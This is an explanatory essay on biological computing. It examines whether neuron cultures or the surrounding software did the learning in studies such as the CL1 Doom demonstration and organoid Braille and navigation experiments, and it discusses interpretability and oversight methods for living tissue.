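Here s is the list of spike counts, W is a table of weights, c holds a constant (the "bias") for each action, and z holds the 54 scores. Actions with higher scores are more likely. Cole fixed c at zero so that the choice of action would depend only on the spikes.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains both W and the encoder. Adjusting the encoder is awkward, because backpropagation cannot pass through living cells. Cole's program gets round this by having the encoder choose its stimulation partly at random, then making choices more likely if they preceded a better result than expected. Leaving out PPO's limit on the size of each change, the rule is

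Δφ ∝ A ∂ ln p(u|x; φ)/∂φ

where φ stands for the encoder's weights, x for the state of the game, u for the stimulation chosen and A for how far the outcome beat expectations. No term in this rule describes the tissue. The algorithm should therefore work with any medium that responds to pulses fairly consistently, whether or not the medium can learn.

The culture also receives feedback pulses when rewards go up or down, so PPO in the software and plasticity in the cells may both be improving the player.

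### What Cole's tests establish

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that selects an action in each situation. Cole warns in his notes that a decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it begins to play the game itself. He was writing about an optional decoder with an extra layer, which he left off by default, though Buntz applies the warning to the whole demonstration. Cole also suspected that the random spikes in Cortical Labs' simulator might have caused the problem.

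A decoder that receives only spikes cannot locate the enemies, but it can learn habits that work well on average. Cole describes agents that got used to running straight towards a piece of armour. The decoder can easily store such a habit in a constant term. Fixing that term at zero makes this harder but still possible, because if a culture fires at a steady rate, Ws is roughly the same at every step and acts as a constant.

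To show that the cells matter, Cole replaced their spike counts with zeros or random numbers. This is an ablation, a test that removes or replaces one part of a system to find out what it contributed. He reports that the system learned only with real spikes, and concludes that "the CL1 is doing the learning".

The result of the zero test was almost guaranteed. When s and c are both zero, every score is zero whatever the weights in W are, so the player picks each action with a probability of 1 in 54 and the encoder cannot affect the game. In the test with random numbers, the actions no longer depend on the game, so training can produce at most a fixed preference for some actions. The tests do confirm that information about the game reaches the decoder only through the spikes, with no hidden route around the cells.

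Tests that replace the culture's signal with zeros or noise don't show that the cells changed. If someone replaced the culture with copper wires, each carrying the stimulation from one electrode group straight to the decoder, PPO could train the encoder to send strong pulses down the third wire when an enemy appears on the left, and train the decoder to turn left when that wire is active. The player would then fail if the signal in the wires were replaced with zeros or noise, even though the wires had learned nothing.

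Neurons transform a signal in more complicated ways than wires do, which may help the software even if the neurons don't learn. A medium with complicated responses can make a task easier for a simple decoder without changing at all, which is the idea behind reservoir computing. Scientific American reports that the hybrid outperformed the algorithm running alone and takes this as a sign that the cells contributed to the learning. The cells may well have contributed to the performance, but they could have done so without learning.

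Cole responds that the cells are not static, because earlier feedback changes how they respond to the same pulses. In one test he froze the encoder's weights and the reward still improved. This is the strongest evidence in his notes, and the documentation for the project, also called DOOM Neuron, presents it as proof that the neurons learn. However, the decoder's weights stay trainable by default, and Cole does not mention freezing them too. The reward could also have improved because the decoder adapted to a fixed encoder and an unchanging culture. Cole gives no figures for this test, so nobody can compare the improvement with the ordinary variation between runs.

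### An ablation gap without any neurons

Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, tried Cole's ablations without any cells. On a rented graphics processor, the player passed a modest score in 27% of episodes with what he calls the intact signal, 7% with random numbers and 8% with zeros. It killed no enemies in any condition. Buntz concludes that a structured signal matters, but says that only a test with a live culture could show whether neurons learn.

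Even the narrower conclusion is doubtful. With no culture attached, the intact signal presumably came from the simulator, which generates synthetic spikes by default, according to Cortical Labs' *Simulator-Only Components*, though the user can supply a recording or another source. If Buntz kept the default, the intact signal was as unrelated to the game as the noise that replaced it. The difference in performance would then need another explanation, such as the size of the counts. Larger counts push the decoder's scores further apart, so the player repeats a few actions instead of switching between many, and that alone might keep it alive longer.

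The sample is also smaller than the title suggests. Fifteen random starting points under three conditions make 45 players, each trained for only ten episodes. Those episodes account for 450 of the 451 "runs" on that processor. Buntz found that some starting points led to quick improvement and others to none, whatever the condition.

A better noise control would shuffle recorded spikes in time. The decoder would receive numbers of the same size and spread, but unrelated to the current state of the game.

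### Controls that would separate software from tissue

Let P(s, t) be the performance of a player with software state s and tissue state t, with 0 for before training and 1 for after. The total gain then splits into three parts:

P(s₁,t₁) − P(s₀,t₀) = [P(s₁,t₀) − P(s₀,t₀)] + [P(s₀,t₁) − P(s₀,t₀)] + I

The first bracket is the gain from pairing the trained software with the original tissue, and the second is the gain from pairing the trained tissue with the original software. I is the remainder, which comes from the software and tissue having adapted to each other.

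With two software components, an engineer would simply measure all four combinations. With living tissue, P(s₁,t₀) is out of reach after training, because the untrained culture no longer exists and nobody can restore it. A second untrained culture can stand in for it, but cultures vary. The remaining options are indirect:

| Test | If only the software learned | If the tissue learned usefully |
|---|---|---|
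| Freeze the encoder and decoder, and continue the feedback | Improvement stops | Improvement continues |
| Put the original software back on the trained culture | Performance returns to its starting level | Some of the gain may remain |
| Train the same software on a medium that responds but cannot learn | Performance is similar | Performance is worse |
| Give the culture feedback unrelated to its performance | No difference | Improvement shrinks |

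The medium in the third test could be a surrogate model (software fitted to the culture's responses and then frozen) or a culture treated with a drug that blocks NMDA receptors. The drug would alter the neurons' firing as well as their plasticity, however. For the fourth test, experimenters can record the pulses that one culture's actions trigger and deliver the same sequence to another culture. Both cultures then receive equal amounts of stimulation, but only the first does so as a result of its own actions.

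If I is large, the learning can't be attributed to the neurons or the software alone. An encoder might come to rely on a response that its own pulses have strengthened, in which case neither the trained encoder with fresh tissue nor the trained tissue with a fresh encoder would play well. This is the hardest case for oversight because overseers could neither preserve the behaviour by saving the software nor explain it by inspecting the software.

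### The navigation study

Zhou and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity by keeping the encoder, decoder and feedback rule fixed throughout each trial. This holds s constant, so a change in performance during a trial has to come from t or from chance.

The task was to find food on a six-by-six grid by following its smell. A sensor gave one of three readings, depending on whether the smell was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. The culture could turn left, go forward or turn right. A three-line program could choose a sensible action for each reading, so the experiment tested whether a culture could learn a very simple rule.

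The encoder sent the reading to a group of electrodes in the middle of the chip, which all pulsed together, so only the pulse rate carried information. With a range of 4 to 40 pulses per second, for example, 4 meant "left", 22 meant "ahead" and 40 meant "right". The decoder counted spikes in three regions around the edge, compared each count with that region's earlier spontaneous activity, and chose the action assigned to the region that was most active relative to that baseline. Neither the encoder nor the decoder could convert the pulse rate at the centre into activity in a particular edge region, so the culture had to do it.

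The reward was 2 for reaching food and -0.2 for hitting a wall. For any other step, it was the change in the strength of the smell. After a positive reward, the culture received short regular bursts at 100 pulses per second. After a zero or negative reward, it received random pulses. This feedback lasted twice as long as the step before it.

The strength of the smell depends on the distance to the food, and turning on the spot doesn't change that distance. As the team describes the rule, even a correct turn would therefore bring on the random pulses, just as a mistake would. Only well-timed forward moves would reliably bring on the regular bursts.

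The team used 26 cultures and about 4,000 hours of real-time play to search for good stimulation settings. They varied six parameters, including the current, the length of each pulse and the range of pulse rates, which gave 1,296 combinations. In the first stage, 16 cultures played 30 steps per setting. The team then tested 64 settings in a second stage on ten other cultures, with four repeats of each, and kept 12. In the second stage, one group of cultures played 150 steps without a break, while the other played five 30-step episodes with two minutes' rest between them.

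The selected cultures scored 3.6 times the culture baseline in the sessions without rests and 5.6 times in the sessions with rests. The baseline was a recording of spontaneous activity played into the decoder. A recording cannot respond to the game, so the higher scores show that the live cultures responded usefully, but they don't show that the cultures learned to do so.

The team also compared the cultures with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement learning program. The cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the DQN in the unbroken sessions and 1.25 times as much in the sessions with rests. Zhou and colleagues tuned the DQN carefully, over roughly 9,500 configurations, but 150 steps is very little experience for a DQN. It matched the cultures when given at least four times as many episodes, and with far more it reached about 75% of the maximum score. The comparison supports a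 claim about learning from little data on one small task. Simulating 150 steps takes almost no computer time, whereas a culture needed between 15 and 30 minutes at the best settings.

### Evidence that the cultures changed

The best evidence for learning is agreement, the share of steps on which the decoded action matched the sensor reading. Random choice among three actions would give 33%. For the sessions with rests, Zhou and colleagues report these figures:

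| Condition | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of settings | 39% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 53% |
| Bottom 1% of settings | 21% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Nutrient fluid, no cells | 7% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Top recordings, actions reassigned | 32% | 33% | 33% | 32% | 29% |

A fixed medium would not improve from one episode to the next, so the rise in the top row suggests that the tissue changed. But nearly all of that rise came in the last episode. Among the top 10% of settings, the rise was smoother but smaller, from 35% to 42%.

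The control with no cells rules out the possibility that the electrodes solved the task by picking up their own stimulation. It is less informative about a medium that responds but does not learn. Agreement of 9% is far below chance, which suggests that the decoder kept choosing the same action when it detected few or no spikes and the agent got stuck.

For the last row of the table, the team took the most successful recordings and reassigned the three decoding regions to different actions. Agreement fell to about chance. This shows that success depended on where the spikes occurred. However, some decline was inevitable because the team had picked these recordings for scoring well under the original assignment.

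In the most informative of the five reassignments, the team swapped left and right but kept the forward region, and about two-thirds of the upward trend survived. Most of the improvement therefore came from going forward at the right moments. Zhou and colleagues also attribute the learning mainly to the forward action, which would be expected if the feedback rule did not reward correct turns.

With the settings in the bottom row, agreement started below chance and fell further, although the cells, decoder and feedback logic were the same as in the successful trials. Zhou and colleagues interpret the decline as real adaptation in a direction unrelated to the task, because the dish without cells showed no such decline. If they are right, this matters for alignment, because an engineer who had read all the feedback code could not have predicted whether a culture would move towards the goal or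 away from it. That would have depended on details such as pulse strength and length.

The cultures may instead have become exhausted or less responsive. Their score would then move toward that of an empty dish, which was 9%, and it did fall from 21% to 16%. Measuring how strongly the cultures responded to a standard pulse before and after each session would help distinguish the two explanations.

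The study also did not test feedback unrelated to performance. By the fifth episode, activity that had begun near the central electrodes had spread into the outer regions. Repeated stimulation might have caused this spread regardless of the feedback. The results are good evidence that the cultures changed in ways that helped, but weaker evidence that the feedback caused those changes. The pole-balancing study by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues gave stronger evidence of the feedback's effect because it compared adaptive feedback with random feedback and with none.

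### Choosing 12 settings out of 1,296

If none of the 1,296 settings tried had any effect, about 13 would still beat the 99th percentile of random play by luck. The second stage guards against this, because a setting that was only lucky the first time has no advantage in new cultures. But the team then selected again within the second stage and took the headline scores from the same data, so those scores are probably somewhat too high.

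If the team chose settings because they showed improvement, that choice would build the upward trend into the result, and the team does describe the 12 settings as ones that "consistently demonstrated learning across multiple episodes". Choosing trials by total score could explain less of the trend, because it should raise scores in all five episodes about equally.

The pattern of the 12 settings is reassuring because isolated flukes would be unlikely to produce it. All 12 used the strongest current, the same minimum pulse rate and the same number of stimulation periods per step. The parameters that varied had three, two and two values, which make exactly 12 combinations, so the team seems to have kept a whole block of neighbouring settings.

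Zhou and colleagues also applied the chosen settings to different cultures in different sessions and report that learning was reproduced. This is the right kind of test because those cultures weren't used to choose the settings, but they describe it only briefly and leave open how far the settings transfer. They also acknowledge that the effects of one setting may have carried over into the next, since cultures rested only two minutes between trials. A more convincing test would fix the 12 settings in advance, run them on new cultures alongside unrelated feedback, and report every trial.

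Even in this study, software deserves part of the credit. The tissue may have done the learning within a session, but an optimisation program and its human operators found the conditions that allowed it to learn. They contributed six numbers, which anyone can read and change.

### Trained readouts and untrained tissue

Reservoir computing usually makes it clearer where the training happened. The best-known example with an organoid is Brainoware, which Hongwei Cai, Feng Guo and colleagues described in *Nature Electronics* in 2023. *'Biocomputer' combines brain tissue with silicon hardware* (Tozer, 2024) presents it as a hybrid machine that can recognise voices. The organoid sits between two ordinary computing components. One turns sound into patterns of pulses. The other is an output layer, which Guo explains in a conference abstract is trained to interpret the organoid's activity.

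Brainoware's output layer is simple. The review *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* lists logistic regression for the speech task (78% accuracy) and linear regression for predicting a chaotic equation (a score of 0.82). Both calculate weighted sums of neural activity, as Cole's *Doom* decoder does. Brainoware is a counterexample to the argument that the cells do the learning if the decoder is linear, because its designers trained a linear layer.

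Training may also have changed the organoid. Another review, *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, reports that accuracy on the speech task rose from about 51% to 78% with training, and that the connections between active parts of the organoid changed. This improvement could have come from the output layer, the organoid or both. To find out which, experimenters can keep the output layer fixed while stimulating the organoid further, or block the organoid's plasticity and see whether the improvement disappears.

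*Role of non-linear data processing on speech recognition task* (Abreu Araujo, Riou and colleagues, 2020) examines how processing the sound contributes to the result when the reservoir is made of magnetic devices rather than living cells. The same question applies to organoids, since a well-designed encoder can do much of the computation before any neuron fires.

The Braille study from Bristol is a good case for working out whether the neurons or the software learned. Liu and colleagues designed their encoder by hand. They divided the touch sensor into eight regions and calculated four features for each, such as the amount and duration of contact. Each feature set one property of the pulses at the corresponding electrode. The organoid therefore received 32 numbers for each letter, and the classifier received eight spike counts from the organoid.

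Let Y be the letter, U the stimulation and S the spike counts. Since the organoid learns about the letter only through the stimulation, information theory guarantees that

I(Y; S) ≤ I(Y; U)

where I now stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The organoid cannot add information about the letter. It can only rearrange what is there, perhaps into a form that a simple classifier handles better, and it may lose some on the way. The 61% accuracy with one organoid shows that a good deal of information survived. To find out whether the organoid helped, one would train the same classifier on the 32 numbers directly. If that classifier did better than 61%, the organoid made the task harder.

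Pressing harder on one region of the sensor did not always produce more spikes at its electrode, so the organoids were transforming the signal rather than passing it on unchanged. That transformation was not necessarily useful.

The gain from using three organoids also has more than one possible explanation. Separately they scored 59%, 62% and 67%, and together they scored 83%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the organoids complement one another because they respond in similar but not identical ways. They also point out that a classifier tends to do better with more inputs, and here it had 24 spike counts instead of eight. Stimulating a single organoid three times with the same letter and combining the responses would show how much of the gain comes from having more measurements. The three-organoid system also handled noise better, but the team added the noise to the spike counts after recording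 them, so the test measured the robustness of the classifier rather than that of the organoids.

Liu told Ferreira (2026), in *Computers Made of Human Brain Tissue Identify Braille Letters In Breakthrough*, that the aim was not to prove that organoids could read Braille as people do. The experiment also does not show that the organoids learned anything or changed permanently.

The team therefore trains only the classifier, but its weights are specific to particular organoids. A large weight on the fifth electrode is valid only while the cells near that electrode keep responding as they did when the team fitted the classifier.

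## Reading the internal state of living tissue

A CL1 has 60 usable electrodes, or one for roughly every 13,000 neurons. Someone overseeing a culture therefore has one chance to record a small, uneven sample of its activity and has to infer the rest. A language model's developer can record all of the model's activity and get the same values by running the input again.

### From voltages to spikes

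A spike becomes hard to tell from noise about a tenth of a millimetre from the cell that fired it. Circles of that radius around the sixty electrodes cover 1.9 of the array's eight square millimetres, so perhaps three-quarters of the neurons are out of range of every electrode. Those within range sit close together, and their spikes often overlap.

Each electrode measures a voltage 25,000 times a second. Detection software marks a spike whenever the voltage swings further from its average than noise usually would. A common rule sets the threshold at

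T = k · median(|V|) / 0.6745

where V is the filtered voltage and k is usually four or five. The rule uses the median because a few large spikes barely affect it, and the division converts it into the standard deviation that ordinary bell-curve noise would have. With a low k, some of the "spikes" are noise. With a high k, the software misses the more distant cells. The number of spikes in a recording therefore depends partly on a setting that somebody chose.

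Spike sorting is the attempt to work out which spikes came from the same neuron. A spike's shape on an electrode depends on the cell's type and position, so sorting software groups similar shapes and treats each group as one neuron. On a dense array, a single spike reaches several electrodes, and the pattern across them helps locate the cell. The CL1's electrodes are about a third of a millimetre apart, if they are evenly spaced, so two electrodes will rarely pick up the same cell.

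The CL1's software detects spikes but doesn't sort them by cell. According to Cortical Labs' documentation, each spike record contains an electrode number, a time and 75 voltage samples, running from one millisecond before detection to two milliseconds after, but nothing that identifies a cell. Schottlender and colleagues use "spike sorting" in their digit study to mean detection. The company's ready-made applications omit raw voltages from their recordings by default to save storage. Unless the user changes that setting, an auditor can't later repeat the detection with a different threshold.

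All of this is difficult to check because, as Hogan and colleagues point out, living networks have no stable "ground truth" outside patch-clamp experiments, in which a glass pipette sealed onto one cell measures its voltage directly. An array's recordings also vary with the distance to the cell, the material between cells and the cells' maturity. The company therefore designed the CL1 more for consistency from trial to trial than for absolute accuracy.

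### Denser arrays, electrodes in three dimensions, and imaging

Much denser arrays exist. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) describes experiments on cultures using a chip with 26,400 electrodes in an area of 3.85 by 2.10 millimetres, almost exactly that of the CL1's array. The chip can record from only 1,024 electrodes at a time. The team first recorded spontaneous activity across the whole chip, then selected the 1,024 electrodes with the largest spikes. They stimulated the culture through 32 of these and recorded only from the other 992, because the stimulating electrodes gave noisy recordings.

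If neurons were packed as densely as in a CL1, such a chip would still have nearly 800 neurons for each electrode being read. Choosing the electrodes with the largest spikes also biases the sample towards cells that are large, nearby or happened to be active beforehand. Experimenters can cover the whole chip in about 26 passes, but they can't tell whether cells recorded in different passes would have fired together.

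A flat chip can't record from the inside of an organoid. Some laboratories wrap soft electrode meshes around the tissue or let it grow through them, and others insert thin silicon needles made for animal brains. Neuropixels, the best-known of these needles, has 960 recording sites and can record from 384 at once. A needle samples cells along a line and damages some when inserted, while a mesh around the outside mostly samples the surface.

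Calcium imaging uses light instead. Researchers make the neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the cell fires, and then film the neurons through a microscope. One film can follow thousands of individual cells and show where each one is. But the glow takes tenths of a second to fade, and many microscopes capture only a few to a few dozen images a second. The film therefore can't show which of two cells fired a few milliseconds earlier, and spike-timing-dependent plasticity depends on that order.

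Better instruments are also expensive. A two-photon microscope, which can image cells below the surface, typically costs several hundred thousand dollars, compared with $35,000 for a whole CL1. Makers of high-density arrays mostly give prices only on request. *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (Barros, López Bernal and Scherer, 2026) proposes that researchers report the interface's channel count, coverage, noise and stimulation precision, because these limit which activity anyone can observe or alter. An overseer would want these specifications for the same reason.

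### Probes become decoders

A linear probe is one of the simplest interpretability tools. A researcher records a model's intermediate values, h, for many sentences with known labels, such as true and false statements, then fits weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 for one label and near 0 for the other. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe works on new sentences, h contains the information in a form that is easy to extract.

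With spike counts in place of h, the probe is a decoder, like the Braille classifier. Its accuracy can depend heavily on which features of the activity it uses. When Schottlender and colleagues encoded brightness as pulse rate, a decoder that used spike counts in successive time windows told 0 from 1 with up to 85.9% accuracy before feedback, while one that used only the earliest spikes reached 67.2%. The first figure is the best of three sessions and the second is the best of seven, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, testing only the second decoder would have led to an underestimate of how much information could be decoded from the culture's activity.

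In both software and tissue, a successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. A failed probe is much less informative in tissue than in software. If a probe has access to all of a software model's values at some layer and fails, the information is either absent from that layer or in a more complicated form than the probe can detect. When a decoder fails on recordings from 60 electrodes, the information may also be in cells that no electrode can detect.

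### Silencing cells

An ablation can test whether a network uses some piece of information. In software, researchers set chosen values to zero or to an average, rerun the input, and then restore the originals. In living tissue, they need a drug, light or an electric current to remove part of the activity.

Drugs are the least selective method. Tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison, blocks the channels that produce spikes and silences nearly everything it reaches. A drug that blocks one kind of receptor removes only one kind of signalling, but it does so throughout the dish. Light can be more selective. In optogenetics, researchers use a virus or genetic engineering to give neurons a protein that excites or inhibits them under light. In 2024, Andrews and colleagues used optogenetics to reduce firing across slices of human hippocampus, removed during epilepsy surgery, while recording from them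 on a high-density array. This is a real ablation with a measured result, although it altered the activity of a network rather than a particular computation. Current from an electrode can also permanently destroy nearby cells.

The results of silencing cells in a living network are also hard to interpret. A behaviour may survive because the silenced cells were irrelevant to it, or because the remaining cells adjusted and took over. It may disappear because the silenced cells carried the relevant information, or only because they kept the rest of the network active enough to respond.

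### Patching needs precise writing

Activation patching tests a more specific claim. Suppose a language model completes a sentence with "Paris" when the sentence mentions France and with "Rome" when it mentions Italy. A researcher runs the model on the Italy version but replaces a few intermediate values with those stored from the France version. If the output changes to "Paris", those values carried information about the country.

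To do the same in a culture, an experimenter would record the spikes that stimulus A evokes in certain cells, then make those cells fire the same pattern during stimulus B while preventing the spikes they would otherwise fire. The rest of the culture would have to be in the same state both times. The CL1's interface lets a program choose electrodes, currents and times, but a pulse excites whichever cells and passing fibres are near the electrode.

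Animal experiments have come closer. In 2019, Carrillo-Reid, Yuste and colleagues trained mice to lick when they saw a certain striped pattern, then used focused light to activate a few of the neurons that normally responded to it. The mice licked more reliably, and in some cases activating two well-chosen neurons was enough. The experiment added activity to chosen cells without overwriting the activity of the others, so it did only half of what a patch does. The researchers also had to identify the neurons beforehand by imaging them while the mice looked at the pattern.

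Researchers can stimulate neurons more precisely if they can predict what combinations of electrodes will do. *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (2026) reports a test on retinal ganglion cells, which carry the eye's output to the brain. The team fitted a model of each cell's electrical behaviour using its responses to one electrode at a time, then used the model to predict whether the cell would fire when several electrodes delivered current together. The predictions were right 90.6% of the time. These cells lie in a thin, well-studied layer, so prediction would probably be harder in a crowded culture. Patching would also need correct predictions for many cells at once. At 90.6% accuracy, if the errors were independent, the predictions for 20 cells would all be right only about 14% of the time.

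### Sparse features from a sample of cells

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It describes each set of intermediate values h as a combination of features from a long learned list, D, with most of the amounts z equal to zero:

minimise ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then name each feature by looking at what activates it. Neuroscientists used sparse coding long before it became popular for language models, and some are now applying the newer methods to brain recordings.

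Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, put a sparse autoencoder inside POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from 256 mice to infer what an animal was seeing or doing from its neural activity. They used calcium recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching moving stripes. Adding the autoencoder lowered the model's accuracy at identifying the stripes' direction or flicker rate from about 45% to just above 40%, still well above chance. But it made the units more selective, with the median unit responding to 40% of the combinations of direction and rate instead of 90%. Switching off the units associated with one property made the model worse at identifying that property.

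However, those units belong to the transformer, so switching them off shows what the decoding software relied on, which may not be what the mouse's brain relied on. The same test on a living computer would audit its decoder.

Other researchers fit sparse features to recordings directly. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a method, DUNL, that separated the overlapping responses of dopamine neurons into two components, one for how noticeable an event was and one for its value. Zimnik, An and colleagues, in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, looked for patterns that many neurons share. In monkeys reaching for a target, their method found separate patterns for preparing the movement, carrying it out and holding the arm still. Unlike earlier methods, it did not need data on when each of these occurred.

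These successes came from the brains of subjects whose behavior the scientists could observe. Zimnik and colleagues warn that many sets of patterns usually fit the same recording equally well. Their method picks the set in which each pattern is active least often, which works if the underlying processes happen at different times. When two processes overlap for more than about 58% of their duration, the method mixes them. That could be a serious problem in cultures, whose neurons often fire in bursts lasting a few hundred milliseconds.

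Sampling adds a limit that the mathematics can't remove. Suppose some process depends on 100 of a culture's 800,000 neurons, and experimenters record perfectly from 1,000 neurons chosen at random. The chance that they record none of the 100 is

(1 − 100/800,000)^1000 ≈ 0.88

If 8,000 neurons take part, the sample will contain about ten of them, and a good method may find the pattern. Recording a few cells can therefore reveal activity spread widely through the tissue, but it will usually miss a small specialised group.

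### Surrogate models

A surrogate model offers a way round some of these difficulties. Researchers record how a living network responds to many inputs, fit a software model to predict the responses, then study the software, which they can read, patch and rerun as they like. If xᵢ is the i-th stimulus and rᵢ the recorded response, they choose the model's weights ψ to make

Σᵢ ‖rᵢ − f(xᵢ; ψ)‖²

as small as possible, or use a similar measure suited to spike counts. They hold back some stimuli during fitting and use them for testing.

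The most developed examples come from vision research, where people often call such models digital twins. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers showed mice 5,100 natural images while imaging thousands of neurons, and trained a network to predict the neurons' responses. They then used the network to design new images and tested them on the same neurons. This is a stronger test than using held-out photographs, because the network must correctly predict responses to images chosen for their predicted effect.

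Surrogates usually fit some cells better than others. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) fitted models to neurons in two visual areas of monkeys, and kept a neuron only if the correlation between its predicted and average actual responses to new images was above 0.4. This kept 84% of neurons in the first area, V1, and 52% in V4, which responds to more complicated shapes. At a correlation of 0.4, the predictions account for only about 16% of the variation in those average responses. Leaving out badly predicted neurons is reasonable for studying vision, but an overseer can't assume that those neurons are harmless.

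Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a much larger model on neural activity from the visual cortex of several mice watching natural videos. The model has a shared core, which learns what the mice have in common, and a smaller part fitted to each mouse. With little extra training, it predicted the responses of new mice. It also accurately predicted responses to kinds of stimulus absent from its training, such as moving dots and noise patterns. The team then applied it to a mouse whose wiring other researchers had mapped, and found that what it had learned about each neuron's responses helped predict the neuron's anatomical type and connections.

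This is the best evidence that a surrogate can capture more than its training examples, but it comes from an organ that evolved to process images and has a similar layout in every mouse. A culture has no equivalent function, and two cultures may have different layouts.

### A model of organoid activity

Tanveer, Mostajo-Radji and Wang (2026), in *A discrete generative model of neuronal spiking activity on microelectrode arrays*, tried something similar with recordings from human brain organoids and slices of human hippocampus. The recordings came from at most six organoids and two patients. After the team cut out the bursts of activity and set some aside for testing, fewer than eleven minutes remained for training.

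The model first learned a vocabulary of 961 motifs, small patterns of spikes covering a patch of the array for 36 milliseconds. It then learned to predict which motifs would occur and where. Recordings largely shared the vocabulary, as knowing which recording a clip came from reduced the uncertainty about its motifs by only 9%. This is encouraging for building one tool that works on many pieces of tissue.

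The model predicted where activity would occur much better than when. The team hid part of each clip and had the model fill it in. It achieved 80% to 98% of the highest score its vocabulary allowed when predicting which electrodes would be active, but only 4% to 6% when predicting when each one would fire, to within six milliseconds. It also had some help from summary statistics computed from the whole clip, including the hidden part.

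A much cruder method, a fixed map of how often each electrode was active in a given recording, beat all the trained models at predicting both place and time. Its average precision for place was 0.68, where 1 is perfect, but this fell to 0.03 when the team withheld which recording each clip came from. Most of the predictable structure was therefore due to which electrodes were usually busy in a particular piece of tissue.

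The recordings also contained no stimulation. Tanveer and colleagues say designing a controller would require a model of how tissue responds to stimulation. They also say they have not shown that their model works on tissue it wasn't trained on. The model describes what organoids do without stimulation, so it can't yet substitute for the living part of a computer, which has to turn inputs into answers.

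### A good fit can have the wrong mechanism

Even an excellent surrogate may work differently from the tissue. For example, if a signal x passes through two connections in a row, with strengths a and b, the output is y = abx. Strengths of 2 and 3 produce the same output as 1 and 6, so no recording of x and y can distinguish the two networks. But halving the first connection's strength and adding 1 to the second's would change the output to 4x in one network and 3.5x in the other.

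Real neurons have the same ambiguity. Different mixtures of ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane, can produce nearly identical spikes. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* presents a method that takes a neuron's spike times and returns a population of different model neurons that could have produced them. Two neurons in that population might respond quite differently to a drug or a change in temperature.

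The retinal study shows that a good fit to training data can be a misleading guide to accuracy on new cases. It compared its biophysical model with a general-purpose neural network trained on responses to several electrodes at once, data not used to fit the biophysical model. The network fitted its 27 training cells well, but on cells left out of the training it was right 85.9% of the time, against 90.6% for the biophysical model. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the biophysical model had been fitted to each cell's responses to single electrodes, including the cells left out of the network's training. Still, it suggests that building knowledge of how neurons work into a model can help more than training it on examples of the exact task.

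Oversight depends heavily on knowing how the tissue responds to unusual inputs. A culture controlling a machine might respond normally to every pulse pattern except one that never came up during recording. Nothing in the recordings would lead a surrogate fitted to them to reproduce that exception, and its average score would look just as good. Researchers could search the surrogate for dangerous inputs, and any they found would be worth testing on the tissue, but finding none would be weak evidence of safety. The surrogate also describes the tissue as it was during recording, so it can become inaccurate as the tissue changes.

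### A chip with every transistor recorded

Enough electrodes might solve these problems. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this possibility on a system engineers already understood completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, and treated it as an organism whose three behaviours were the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They could record every transistor without noise and remove any of them, and they applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the chip.

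Removing certain transistors, one at a time, stopped one game from running but left the other two unaffected. Each transistor does a tiny, general job, such as part of an addition, and a game fails if it happens to need that job at a crucial moment. A neuroscientist might therefore be wrong to call one of these a *Donkey Kong* transistor. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although their function is not to represent brightness. Methods for finding shared patterns picked out the chip's clock and its signals for reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but they don't explain how the chip runs a program, and the analyses did not recover the hierarchy from transistors to logic gates to instructions.

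A chip may be a poor model of a brain because it has little redundancy, its parts are nearly identical, and most of what it does depends on a stored program. Damage to a specialised brain region can reveal much more than damage to a transistor. Good neuroscientists also form hypotheses and design experiments to distinguish between them, while Jonas and Kording mostly applied existing analyses to three fixed behaviours. Researchers who were free to write their own test programs might well have worked out how the adder functions.

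The study makes it unlikely that more data alone would be enough to understand a brain, since here the data were complete, but it doesn't show that brains are incomprehensible. Jonas and Kording also make a point that matters more for oversight, which is that even with a complete recording of a brain, neuroscientists would have no way to check whether an algorithm's account of it was correct. People could check the accounts of the chip because they had designed it, as *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* also notes, but no one designed the connections in a culture. Language models are an intermediate case, because nobody designed their weights, but researchers can test an explanation by changing any value and rerunning the model.

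### What neuroscience has explained

Neuroscientists can fairly reply that they have found real mechanisms, often with very little data. The classic example is the spike itself. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an explanation based on the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre thick enough to put a wire inside. Electronics held the voltage across the membrane at a fixed level while they measured the current, and by changing the surrounding salt solution they separated the part carried by sodium from the part carried by potassium. They summarised the results in an equation for the voltage V:

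C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is the current from outside. The other terms are the currents through the sodium channels, the potassium channels and a general leak. The g values set the maximum flow for each current, and the E values are the voltages at which each current stops. m, h and n describe how far the channels have opened or closed, and they change with voltage at different speeds. A small rise in voltage opens sodium channels, which raises the voltage further and produces the spike. The sodium channels then close and the slower potassium channels open, which brings the voltage back down.

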